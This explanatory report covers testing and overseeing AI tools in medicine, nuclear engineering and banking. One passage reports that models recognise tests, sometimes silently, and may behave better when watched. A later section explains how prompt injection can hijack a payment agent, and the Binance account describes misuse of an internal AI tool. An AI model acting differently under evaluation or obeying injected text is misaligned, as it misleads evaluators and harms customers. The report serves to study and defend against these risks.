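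Errors are harder to investigate when a model can give different answers to the same prompt. After a patient is injured, a clinic may send the prompt again and get a good answer, which proves nothing about the first one. Identical answers would help investigators but wouldn't make the tool more accurate, because a fully deterministic model can give the same wrong dose every time.

### Models that recognise a test

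Some language models detect when they are being tested, which engineers don't expect of a relay. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the measured failure rate will be too low.

Developers report on whether models recognize that they are being tested in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 stated such recognition significantly more often than earlier models did. For the larger Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models in mid-2026, Anthropic reported significant rates of test recognition and of reasoning about being graded, and added that the model didn't always put this recognition into words. A deployer therefore can't rule out test recognition by searching the model's written reasoning for phrases like "this looks like a test".

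These observations come from Anthropic's assessments of the models' behaviour, and don't show that either model writes more accurate medical notes when it suspects a test. A missed allergy usually comes from a failed search or a mistake, and recognising the test wouldn't fix the search. Test recognition is a greater concern for the agent in Case C, because the bank also wants to know whether the agent would break a rule to finish its work.

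A model can easily detect a test when the patients are invented, with tidy histories and names like "Test Patient 14". Real past cases are better, and live work is better still. Suppose judges find 10 failures in 1,000 test visits and 25 in 1,000 randomly chosen live visits. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The model might be behaving differently in live use, or the live patients might be harder. Either way, the clinic should stop relying on the lower figure.

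### What an exam score shows

Exams are popular tests of AI because they come with an answer key and a pass mark. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) gave an AI model the general knowledge exam that American reactor operators once had to pass. They used all 14 papers from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, which had 697 scored questions in total. The pass mark was 80%, with no rounding up.

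The study used Gemma 4 31B, an open model small enough to run on one workstation, because many plants can't send their documents to an outside company. It tested the model as released, with access to a search of the Department of Energy's training handbooks, and after further training on 3,577 other exam questions with worked explanations.

| Version of the model | Correct answers | Papers passed |
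|---|---|---|
| As released | 51.9% | 0 of 14 |
| With handbook search (better of two methods) | 64.6% | 0 of 14 |
| With further training | 75.6% | 4 of 14 |
| With both (better of two methods) | 79.8% | 8 of 14 |

The best version scored close to the 80% pass mark, but the margin of error runs from 76.6% to 82.6%, so it is unclear from the study whether it belongs above or below that mark. Hwang and colleagues say that nobody would call a person who passed eight of 14 sittings reliably qualified, and they recommend using such a model only as an assistant.

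Further training raised the overall score by almost 24 points, but the score on questions with a diagram fell from 71% to 65%. There were only 136 such questions, so part of that drop may be due to chance. But a plant that looked only at the overall score would have had no reason to check whether the model had become worse at reading diagrams.

The trained versions also did badly on one exam from 2015. The best of them scored 68%, 11 points below its average for that reactor type, although the original model scored only slightly lower than usual. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the training questions covered the exam's subjects poorly. A user would have seen no sign of that gap in the model's answers.

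Hosted frontier models are much more capable than this one, so its score is a poor guide to theirs. But a better score wouldn't remove the exam's limits. The exam has no questions on a particular plant's systems, operating limits or emergency procedures. Human candidates also had to pass a written exam on their own plant and an operating test. Each question supplies four possible answers and all the facts needed to choose between them. No multiple-choice exam tests whether an assistant would look for missing information, such as the paragraph the engineer needs in Case A. A correct answer also earns full marks even if the reasoning is wrong.

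Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of reliability. Answering 50 out of 50 questions correctly would support an error rate below about 6%. Answering all 697 correctly would support an error rate below about 1 in 230, and only for questions of the same kind.

Medicine has had such results for longer. Hwang and colleagues note that GPT-4, now an old model, reached passing scores on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam. That is good evidence of medical knowledge, but the exam doesn't test whether a model can write up a noisy conversation between a doctor, a patient and a husband who arrived late. Finance exams have a similar gap for the agent in Case C, because they don't test it against fraudsters who change their methods after it makes a mistake.

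Tests based on the documents people use at work better reflect that work. Mapes and colleagues used software to generate 450 questions and answers from one plant's application to raise its power output. None of the smaller models they tested scored above 60%. The strongest models of early 2025 scored up to 100% on a separate set of questions, but typically took about eight minutes per question. These scores are out of date, but the models' sensitivity to small changes in wording is still a good reason to ask each question in several ordinary ways, because engineers won't all use the wording that works.

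For all three cases, the most informative test is a shadow deployment like the one in the FDA's proposed competency assessment, because it lets the deployer judge the system and the staff on the same tasks. If doctors working alone leave out the allergy in 1 visit in 200, a tool that leaves it out in 1 in 1,000 is an improvement, even though it falls far short of any standard for aircraft. The deployer would need to measure separately whether doctors would catch the tool's remaining errors.

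### Choosing which tests to run

A plant can't run every possible test on every tool. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026), from Idaho National Laboratory, proposes a way to choose which tests to run. The method adapts GONUKE, an earlier guide to testing control rooms with their human operators.

GAINE is a grid that combines four phases of a model's life (preparing the data, developing the model, deploying it and monitoring it) with three kinds of evaluation. Verification checks whether the builders made the system correctly, validation checks whether it works for its purpose, and benchmarking compares it with other systems or earlier versions. Each combination has an automated method and one that needs people, so the grid has 24 boxes.

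Boring and colleagues recommend a graded approach and don't expect everyone to fill every cell of the grid. The grid is most helpful for spotting what a test plan has left out. For example, vendors tend to offer automated benchmarks, and a plant that compares these with the grid will see that nobody has yet watched an engineer use the tool on a real task.

Experts may also have to sort data before automated checks can start. This is the case at the laboratory, which is digitising the records of 52 historic research reactors. Many of the records predate any standard way of classifying such documents.

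For a hosted model, the provider controls most of the first two phases, so the deployer can do little about half the grid except ask for evidence. In the other half, the operator in Case A might choose four boxes: automated tests on past screenings, a review by experts before launch, trials with engineers doing their normal work, and regular repeats of all three. GAINE doesn't specify measurements or pass marks for any of these, so the operator has to set them itself, based on the harm it defined at the start and the number of cases it has the resources to judge.

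The framework would also allow a shorter set of tests when a well-established model receives a minor update. This is sensible for a laboratory that trains its own model and knows what it changed. A deployer that rents a model can't tell from a version number whether an update is minor, so it should repeat the full set unless the provider explains the change in enough detail to justify the shorter one.

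## Making human review work

Even a well-tested tool sometimes fails. The usual safeguard is human-in-the-loop review, in which a person approves each output before it takes effect. Some medical software falls outside device regulation only because a clinician can check its recommendations, and nuclear quality rules require someone other than the designer to check a design. Approval also has practical benefits, since the doctor in Case B can see that a patient looks ill, may remember something that isn't in the record, and can explain the decision afterwards.

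However, checking a draft properly takes much more work than approving it with one click. A reviewer needs time, the competence to recognise a mistake, and information that didn't come from the tool. They also need the authority to refuse, which an investigator in Case C doesn't really have if the bank only measures how many payments they clear per hour. The error also has to be visible. The two engineers in Case A who opened all six citations were competent and careful, but they had no independent information, and nothing in the draft showed that a paragraph was missing.

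Human review can work well on visible errors. *For the record*, an overview of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a finding that review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It warns that omissions may be harder to find.

### How many errors get through

Suppose a hospital group produces 10,000 AI-drafted notes a day, 1% of them contain a serious error, and reviewers miss 30% of those errors. The number that get through is

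10,000 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 30

So 30 serious errors enter patients' records every day, each with a doctor's signature. Without review there would be 100.

These three numbers affect one another. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) points out that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept an error without noticing it. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day would see a serious error about once a week if 1% of notes had one, but only about once every ten weeks at 0.1%. Few people keep searching carefully for something that appears five times a year. The table uses invented miss rates to show what could happen.

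| Notes a day | Notes with a serious error | Errors that reviewers miss | Errors left each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 30% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 70% | 35 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 80% | 8 |
| 50,000 | 0.1% | 80% | 40 |

In the second row, the model makes half as many errors, but more get through because reviewers miss more than twice the share of them. In the third row, inattention hardly matters, since only 10 errors would get through even with no review. In the last row, the hospital group uses the tool for five times as many notes and has more errors to deal with than at the start, although the risk per note has fallen by almost three-quarters.

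Careful review also takes a lot of time. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. For 10,000 notes a day, that comes to 750 hours, or 90 minutes for each of the 500 doctors who would sign them. A hospital that bought the tool to save doctors' time will be reluctant to require this much review, and a doctor who is running late will probably cut the checking first.

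### Doctors who accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. A doctor at NYU Langone, a New York health system, says busy people are particularly prone to it because "it is easy to just copy and paste" (*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, Becker's Hospital Review).

A randomised trial in Pakistan measured automation bias in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

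Half the physicians received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Only half of the first group's cases had wrong advice, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

The trial shows that a 20-hour course isn't enough to protect doctors from bad AI advice. It doesn't predict how much accuracy a real clinic would lose, because no current model gets half of such cases wrong. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors would do better without the tool.

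Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answers with sources and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Most hospitals would accept that result, but in a clinic, 23 patients would have been better off if their doctor had not seen the AI's advice.

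Few trials of this kind have involved bank investigators or plant engineers, so the medical results are the best available guide for Cases A and C. They may be too optimistic for Case C, where fraudsters would look for errors that reviewers miss.

### Clinicians who ignore good advice

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, reversed the usual arrangement by having a model check the clinician. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the officer finishes an important part of it. A green tick means the model found no concerns, a yellow bell marks advice the officer can ignore, and a red alert opens a pop-up the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

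*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics after Penda gave the AI tool to half its clinicians. Physicians who didn't know which visits had involved the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Afterwards, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it reported that they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

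Penda and OpenAI employees wrote the study with one co-author from Nairobi County, so most of the team had an interest in a good result. The figures imply that about a third of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error, which left plenty of room for improvement. A clinic whose doctors make fewer errors might gain less.

Penda had to work hard to get clinicians to use the advice. An earlier version of the tool gave feedback only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. In the new version, red alerts at first appeared too often for incomplete patient histories, so Penda relaxed the threshold to stop clinicians from ignoring the alerts. If a warning arrived after the clinician had explained the treatment to the patient, taking the explanation back was awkward. The tool's effect on treatment errors was small and uncertain until Penda began encouraging its use.

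Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether the tool improved patient outcomes in a randomised trial of 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others, with no significant difference after adjustment. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. Experts rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly when clinicians had the tool.

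The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged that 71.6% of these decisions to follow or ignore the advice weren't clinically justified. Following an alert could greatly affect a patient's care. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer credited the tool with helping her notice an abnormal heart sound in an infant, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

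Telling clinicians to trust AI less might therefore have helped the doctors in Pakistan but made things worse in Nairobi. Reviewers need a way to tell which advice is wrong.

### When doctor and AI together do worse than AI alone

A doctor working with a model doesn't always do better than the model alone. Wu and colleagues gave 101 American generalist physicians cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Each physician wrote treatment plans with conventional resources, with GPT-5.4, and with any tools they liked. Access to AI improved their scores, but they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone.

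The physicians often left out the AI's good suggestions, and those who used it exchanged only about two messages per case. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they actually did and higher than the AI. So the physicians knew useful things that the AI had missed, but they lost points because of how they combined its suggestions with their own.

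Older trials had similar results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial in which GPT-4 helped physicians with patient care decisions but made them slower, and physicians using GPT-4 still didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

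An experiment with radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues suggests a reason. On average, AI predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. If a radiologist and a model both react to the same shadow on a scan, for example, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate signs of disease would be. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

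The trials give limited support for removing doctors from clinics, because they used written cases in which somebody had already gathered the facts. The AI systems in Wu and colleagues' main comparison also made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases when they worked alone, mostly by leaving something out. epocrates describes an article arguing that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians, or than AI under physicians' control, at five basic cognitive tasks. Two of its four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care, though that doesn't make them wrong.

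### Supervisors' doubts

Financial supervisors have a more basic worry, which is that nobody can approve everything an agent does. In a June 2026 speech, Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, said that relying on a person to approve all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic" and that better accountability frameworks might be necessary. (Sarah Breeden is a deputy governor of the Bank of England.)

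The Bank of England had heard similar concerns from industry. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February meeting of experts from banks, technology companies and universities. Some thought human-in-the-loop oversight would become harder to maintain as firms moved agents from the back office into dealings with markets. One member said that errors might become difficult to detect and that firms might need to monitor a system's individual parts in real time, rather than its outputs. These were the members' own views, not Bank policy.

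*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board considered retaining overall accountability more important than keeping a human in the loop. The Financial Stability Board's June consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), still recommends human approval of every decision where accuracy matters more than speed. For other uses, it suggests "human-on-the-loop", where a person steps in periodically or when necessary, or "human-in-command", where people set the agent's degree of autonomy and its limits. Firms and individuals remain accountable even if machines do most of the monitoring.

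The doubts and the demand for a named person are compatible, because someone can be responsible for a process without approving each result. If the bank in Case C stops 10,000 payments a day and an investigator needs three minutes for each, checking them all takes 500 hours of work every day. A named executive could instead answer for which payments the agent handles, how many of them staff check, what those checks find and when the bank switches the agent off.

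Naming a responsible executive does little good unless that person has power over what the agent does. Morrison Foerster explains that, under the OCC's framework, human-on-the-loop generally means active monitoring with the authority and practical ability to intervene. Nobody can intervene in a payment that is final within ten seconds, so an executive responsible for such payments must be able to refuse to let the agent make them. Otherwise, the executive would only take the blame for errors they couldn't prevent. Similarly, an investigator who must approve hundreds of payments a day would be taking responsibility for errors they had no time to find.

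### Showing sources and explanations

Links to sources make checking easier, but they also make wrong answers more convincing. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether each source supported the AI's answer. When physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted the right answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% if they didn't. When physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did.

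These last numbers are small. The researchers didn't assign the support at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources generously. But the result fits Case A, where six accurate citations made a wrong conclusion look sound. The assistant should still show its sources, and the plant should also require the engineer to look for evidence against the conclusion.

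Explanations have similar limits. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

### Adding a second reader

A second doctor tends to overlook some of the same errors as the first, just as a second model does. If the second reviewer misses half of what the first missed, the hospital group's 30 remaining errors fall to 15, but the extra review takes up to another 750 hours. A second review is practical for a few nuclear screenings, but hardly for every clinic note.

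Another model can act as a cheaper second reader. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, in which ChatGPT's advice was again made deliberately wrong in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a score and a coloured light based on ratings by three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. This is the most direct evidence for any of these designs, but the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the light.

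Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than models reviewing their own work, probably because the models in a mixed team shared fewer errors. The gains depended on having a strong model do the final review, so a hospital can't expect an improvement from adding a weaker model as a checker.

### Asking for the person's judgement first

A doctor who has already written down a diagnosis has something to compare with the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and Chen tested this with 70 clinicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The clinician and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 82% when the clinician went first, 85% when the AI did, and 75% with conventional resources. Both orders helped, but a three-point gap among 70 people is too small to show which is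 better.

Having doctors record their own answer before they see the AI's doesn't by itself protect them from automation bias. All the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, and they still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support the wrong one. But the practice leaves a record of every changed answer, so a clinic can count how often its doctors switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's.

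The clinic should also withhold the doctor's opinion from the model until it has answered. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested models on 61 cases with helpful or deliberately misleading comments from a clinician, and found that such comments could make the models' answers better or worse. A model given a doctor's mistaken opinion may repeat the mistake, and the doctor would then take the agreement as confirmation.

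### Planting known errors

The hospital group can plant errors in daily work as well as in tests, but the software must then remove any that reviewers miss before the note enters the record. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimated miss rate is 30%, with an uncertainty range of about 19% to 44%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, including omissions, or the estimated miss rate will be too low.

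The Financial Stability Board suggests investigating people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. But if the agent is right 99.9% of the time, a good reviewer will also approve nearly everything. Planting errors in the recommendations can distinguish that reviewer from one who never reads them.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. If 0.1% of notes contain a serious error, planting one a week for each doctor would make errors about ten times as common. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners check. But none of the medical trials tested planting errors as a remedy, so for now the reason to do it in clinics is to measure how well review works. Doctors may also resent the practice if the hospital uses the results to punish them.

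### Checking the riskiest cases

Reviewers can spend more time on each case if they read fewer of them. Suppose the hospital group spends its 750 hours on the 2,000 riskiest notes, which gives reviewers over 22 minutes for each. If those notes contain 80 of the 100 serious errors and reviewers miss only 10% of them, 8 errors remain in the reviewed notes and 20 in the unread ones, for a total of 28, barely better than the original 30. If the reviewed notes contain only 60 of the errors, the total rises to 46.

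Risk-based sampling depends on how well the deployer can predict where errors will be. Agarwal and colleagues' results support dividing cases between people and AI, but they don't show that a clinic can pick out the risky notes. A bank has an advantage because it knows each payment's amount and whether it can recover the money, so it can have people review the large irreversible payments and leave small reversible ones to the agent.

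The deployer also needs to check a random sample of the outputs it leaves unread. With 20 errors in the other 8,000 notes, a daily sample of 400 would contain one on average, so a single day's result is almost no evidence of how well the selection works. After 20 working days, the expected total is 20 errors, or 40 if the selection is as poor as in the second example, and the hospital could tell the difference. A clinic can't use sampling for medication orders if its vendor relies on the exemption for advice that a doctor reviews, because a doctor has to be able to check every order.

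## Deciding which actions the model may take

A reviewer can correct a draft before anyone relies on it, but if the agent in Case C releases a payment, the money may reach a thief before anyone checks it. The deployer therefore has to assess how much damage the agent could do with each permission before granting it.

Most tools don't need the authority to act alone. The assistant in Case A only has to read documents and save drafts, and the tool in Case B is still useful if a doctor places every order. The bank has a better reason to let its agent act alone, because it stops thousands of payments a day and some of them can't wait for a person to review them.

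### How errors build up

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to investigate a payment, such as finding the customer, reading the account history and looking up the payee. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and a single failure spoils the result, the chance that all 50 succeed is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

So the agent would get about four investigations in ten wrong. To succeed in 95% of investigations, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

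This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, but agents often notice a failed search and try again. If the agent corrects four of every five mistakes, the success rate rises from 61% to about 90%. Failures also tend to cluster in difficult cases, so the agent completes more of the easy ones. The bank should therefore test complete investigations instead of multiplying the scores for single steps.

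Some mistakes are hard to recover from because later steps build on them. If an agent picks the wrong one of two customers with the same name at step three of 50, it may do the remaining 47 steps perfectly and collect a lot of consistent evidence about the wrong person. An agent with permission to act can also change the records it will read later. If it wrongly marks a payee as trusted, it will see that payee listed as trusted in later investigations.

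### Text that the model treats as an instruction

A hosted model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. It usually tells them apart, but nothing in its design guarantees this. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this weakness by putting text in a document or message that the model wrongly treats as an instruction.

Fraudsters can easily try this in Case C, because the agent reads payment references, emails and invoices that strangers wrote. If they succeed, they can use whatever permissions the agent has, so they get money from an agent that can release payments but only a misleading draft from one that just writes drafts. Security engineers call a program with legitimate authority a "confused deputy" when an outsider tricks it into using that authority on their behalf.

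Providers screen for prompt injection and train models to resist it, which makes an attack harder. But a fraudster can try many times and may need to succeed only once. The bank should assume that someone will eventually control the agent's decisions, and limit what that person could make it do.

The operator can also keep strangers' text away from the agent. A separate model with no permissions could read each invoice and pass on only the amount, the date and the account number. Ordinary software would reject anything else, so a hidden instruction would not reach the agent. The separate model could still report a false amount, but software can compare that amount with the payment.

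### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, after using one of the exchange's own AI tools to get closer to its wallets. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers spent five months getting into employees' computers. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September, they infected a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October, they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers.

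Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) adds that the attackers found a credential there that let them run new programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later, they used a script to reach the service that signs Binance's transactions.

It isn't clear how much the AI tool contributed to the theft. Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) and Radar Digital don't identify the model behind the tool, where the model ran, what permissions the tool had or how the attackers used it. The attackers may have typed ordinary requests from the engineer's account, planted text that misled the model, or used the tool only as a route into other systems. The theft is therefore not evidence that a hosted frontier model failed or that prompt injection works against banks. Binance's findings are preliminary, and outside experts are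 to review them.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the use of the victim's own AI the only new element of the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other steps, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an over-broad permission, and says that "none of it required a model". The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were*, attributes the hack to "vibe coding", or programming with AI. This overstates the connection, because although the engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool in June, the September infection came from the fake interview.

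In the theft, the attackers took the first 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes. Binance then suspended withdrawals, but the transfers continued for nearly four hours. Radar Digital explains that the attackers had used the signing service to authorise transfers outside the normal withdrawal system, and Binance had to develop a procedure to revoke that authorisation. Similarly, switching off a bank's agent doesn't automatically cancel the payments it has scheduled or the access it has granted.

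### Limits outside the model

A limit should work even when the model is wrong or someone else controls it. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never release more than $5,000", isn't enough because the model may ignore it. The bank needs to enforce the limit in ordinary software that the model can't change.

Security engineers start from least permission, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The agent in Case C has to read the histories of the accounts involved and answer "hold" or "release". It doesn't need to create payments, edit a payee's details or raise its own limits. The bank can also issue a separate credential for each payment and have it expire after a few minutes, so that a stolen one is of little use.

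The bank can then cap the value of each payment the agent releases and the total per hour. It can also delay each release so that staff or the customer can cancel it. Instant payments leave no time for this.

Independent rules catch some errors within those limits. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, describes "runtime verification", in which software compares a system's behaviour with formal rules while the system runs. The software checks only what the language model does, so it does not need access to the model's internals. In Case C, a rule might forbid any release before the check of the payee's name is complete, and software can enforce that every time, however persuasive the agent's reasoning is. Ferrando's vision paper reports no experiments, and rules stop only the errors that someone thought of, but banks already use simple rules of this kind for human staff.

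The bank should put the check at the last point that every payment has to pass through. If the check is in the agent's own software, an attacker who reaches the payment system by another route avoids it, much as Binance's attackers avoided the withdrawal system.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) gives a nuclear example of a check that doesn't depend on the main system's judgement. A robot patrols a nuclear store while a simple controller compares each radiation reading with two thresholds. The robot slows down if a reading exceeds the lower threshold. If a reading exceeds the higher one, it stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. In both states it ignores commands from the operator or the navigation software, so neither can drive it further into danger. The design works because a stationary robot is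 fairly safe. A bank has no equally safe state, since holding every payment also harms customers.

Staff also need to practise stopping the agent, including at night and when the usual expert is away. A drill should confirm that no payments go out after the agent is stopped and that all its permissions have been revoked.

A language model should not be the last barrier before serious harm, because testing can support only moderate claims about how rarely it fails. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a small language model to move the control rods of a simulated reactor. The model brought the power within 1% of the target in 6% of runs when trained on 1,000 examples, and in 92% when trained on 100,000. With the larger training set, no run ended more than 10% from the target.

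That is impressive progress, but 2,000 runs without a large error are still compatible with a rate of about one in 670. The tests also didn't cover faulty sensors or abnormal conditions. Lee and colleagues present the model as one of several barriers, not as a safety solution on its own. In a real plant, the separate shutdown system would have to work whatever the model did.

### Case C with and without limits

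In the earlier example of 10,000 stopped payments a day, 500 are fraudulent and the agent wrongly releases 2% of them. If 480 of the 500 are for $1,000 each and 20 are for $50,000 each, they total $1.48 million, and the expected loss is $29,600 a day.

Now suppose fraudsters control the agent's decisions for two hours and send $50 million from hacked accounts. The table adds one limit at a time. Staff decide on payments too large for the agent, and they also miss 2% of the fraud.

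| Limits on the agent | Expected loss on an ordinary day | Largest loss in the two-hour attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | $29,600 | $50 million |
| $5,000 per payment | $29,600 | $50 million |
| Also $300,000 per hour | $29,600 | $600,000 |
| Also a 30-minute delay before money leaves | $29,600 or less | $450,000 |

The limits barely change the loss on an ordinary day, because staff make as many mistakes with the large payments as the agent did. The cap on each payment doesn't help against the attack by itself, since the fraudsters can send 10,000 payments of $5,000, but they can't get around the hourly cap that way. The delay lets staff cancel whatever the agent released in the last half hour.

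If such an attack succeeds once in 1,000 days, it adds $50,000 a day to the expected loss when no limits are in place, which is more than all the ordinary errors cost. With every limit in place, it adds $450 a day. A bank that looks only at the agent's error rate would therefore miss most of its expected loss. The frequency of attacks is a guess, but the bank can calculate the largest loss without it.

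These limits also cost money in staff time. If 500 legitimate payments a day are also above $5,000, staff have to examine 520 large payments, which takes 26 hours at three minutes each. The hourly cap must also be high enough for legitimate payments. If the agent normally releases 9,000 of them a day, averaging $500, it needs about $187,500 an hour, and some customers will have to wait on a busy payday. The largest possible loss also depends on how quickly staff can stop the agent. If they took four hours, it would be $1.05 million even with the delay.

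### Building a safety case

Someone still has to explain why the bank's test results, limits and drills are enough. That explanation can take the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Safety cases are an established tool in British nuclear regulation.

It begins with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. For Case C, the claim might be that the agent can release stopped payments of up to $5,000 without approval, because ordinary errors will cost less than $10,000 a day and no attack through the agent can cost more than $600,000. The bank then divides this into smaller claims and looks for evidence supporting each one and reasons to doubt it.

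| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent releases at most 2% of small fraudulent payments | It released 45 of 3,000 in a trial on live payments | Fraudsters may find a new trick |
| It can't release more than $300,000 an hour | Testers tried to exceed the cap and failed | Another route may bypass the cap |
| Staff can stop it within two hours | Timed drills, including at night | Staff knew that a drill was coming |
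| Urgent honest payments reach a person within an hour | Records of waiting times | Several staff may be ill on a busy day |

The argument links the smaller claims to the main one. The $600,000 limit follows from the hourly cap and the time needed to stop the agent. It doesn't depend on how good the model is, so it holds even against a clever new fraud. The limit on ordinary errors is weaker. The 45 failures in the trial support an upper limit of about 1.9%, but only if future fraud resembles the fraud in the trial.

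The doubts are the most useful part for a reviewer. Some safety engineers call them "defeaters", because each could defeat the argument if true. The bank might answer the doubt about drills by holding one without warning. It can't rule out a new trick, so it may have to lower the limit for each payment or have a named executive accept the remaining risk in writing.

Adding more claims doesn't necessarily make a case stronger. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) takes this point from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. If a conclusion needs four independent claims and the bank is 95% confident in each, its confidence in all four is only about 81%. A shorter case that explains well why the evidence matters may therefore be more convincing than a longer one.

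### Updating the case during operation

A safety case can go out of date as soon as criminals change their methods. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose linking the safety case's claims to monitors that run while the system operates. If a monitor detects that an assumption no longer holds, the software marks the claim as "reopened" and attaches a record of what happened. Claims can also have confidence scores, and the software reopens any claim whose score falls below a set level, such as 0.95.

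When engineers change the system, the software would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers would then renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, prioritizing them by safety risk and the cost of the work.

So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before deployment. Their software automatically rewrites sections of the argument when the results of one mathematical checking program change, but engineers must link a second program's results by hand. They demonstrated it on the patrolling robot, whose simple controller they could describe mathematically. The bank could check its payment limits the same way, but nobody can check the hosted model itself like this.

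In Case C, victims may take weeks to report a fraud, so a monitor that relies on confirmed cases will reopen the claim too late. The bank would also need earlier signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in payments to new accounts. Confidence scores may look more exact than they are, because someone has to decide how much each sign should lower them.

### Should a language model write the case?

Writing and maintaining a safety case is slow work. Bloomfield objects to giving it to a language model because the documents may improve while people's understanding of the system gets worse. A safety case is supposed to show that the people who accept a risk understand it, but a model can produce a coherent argument that none of them could explain.

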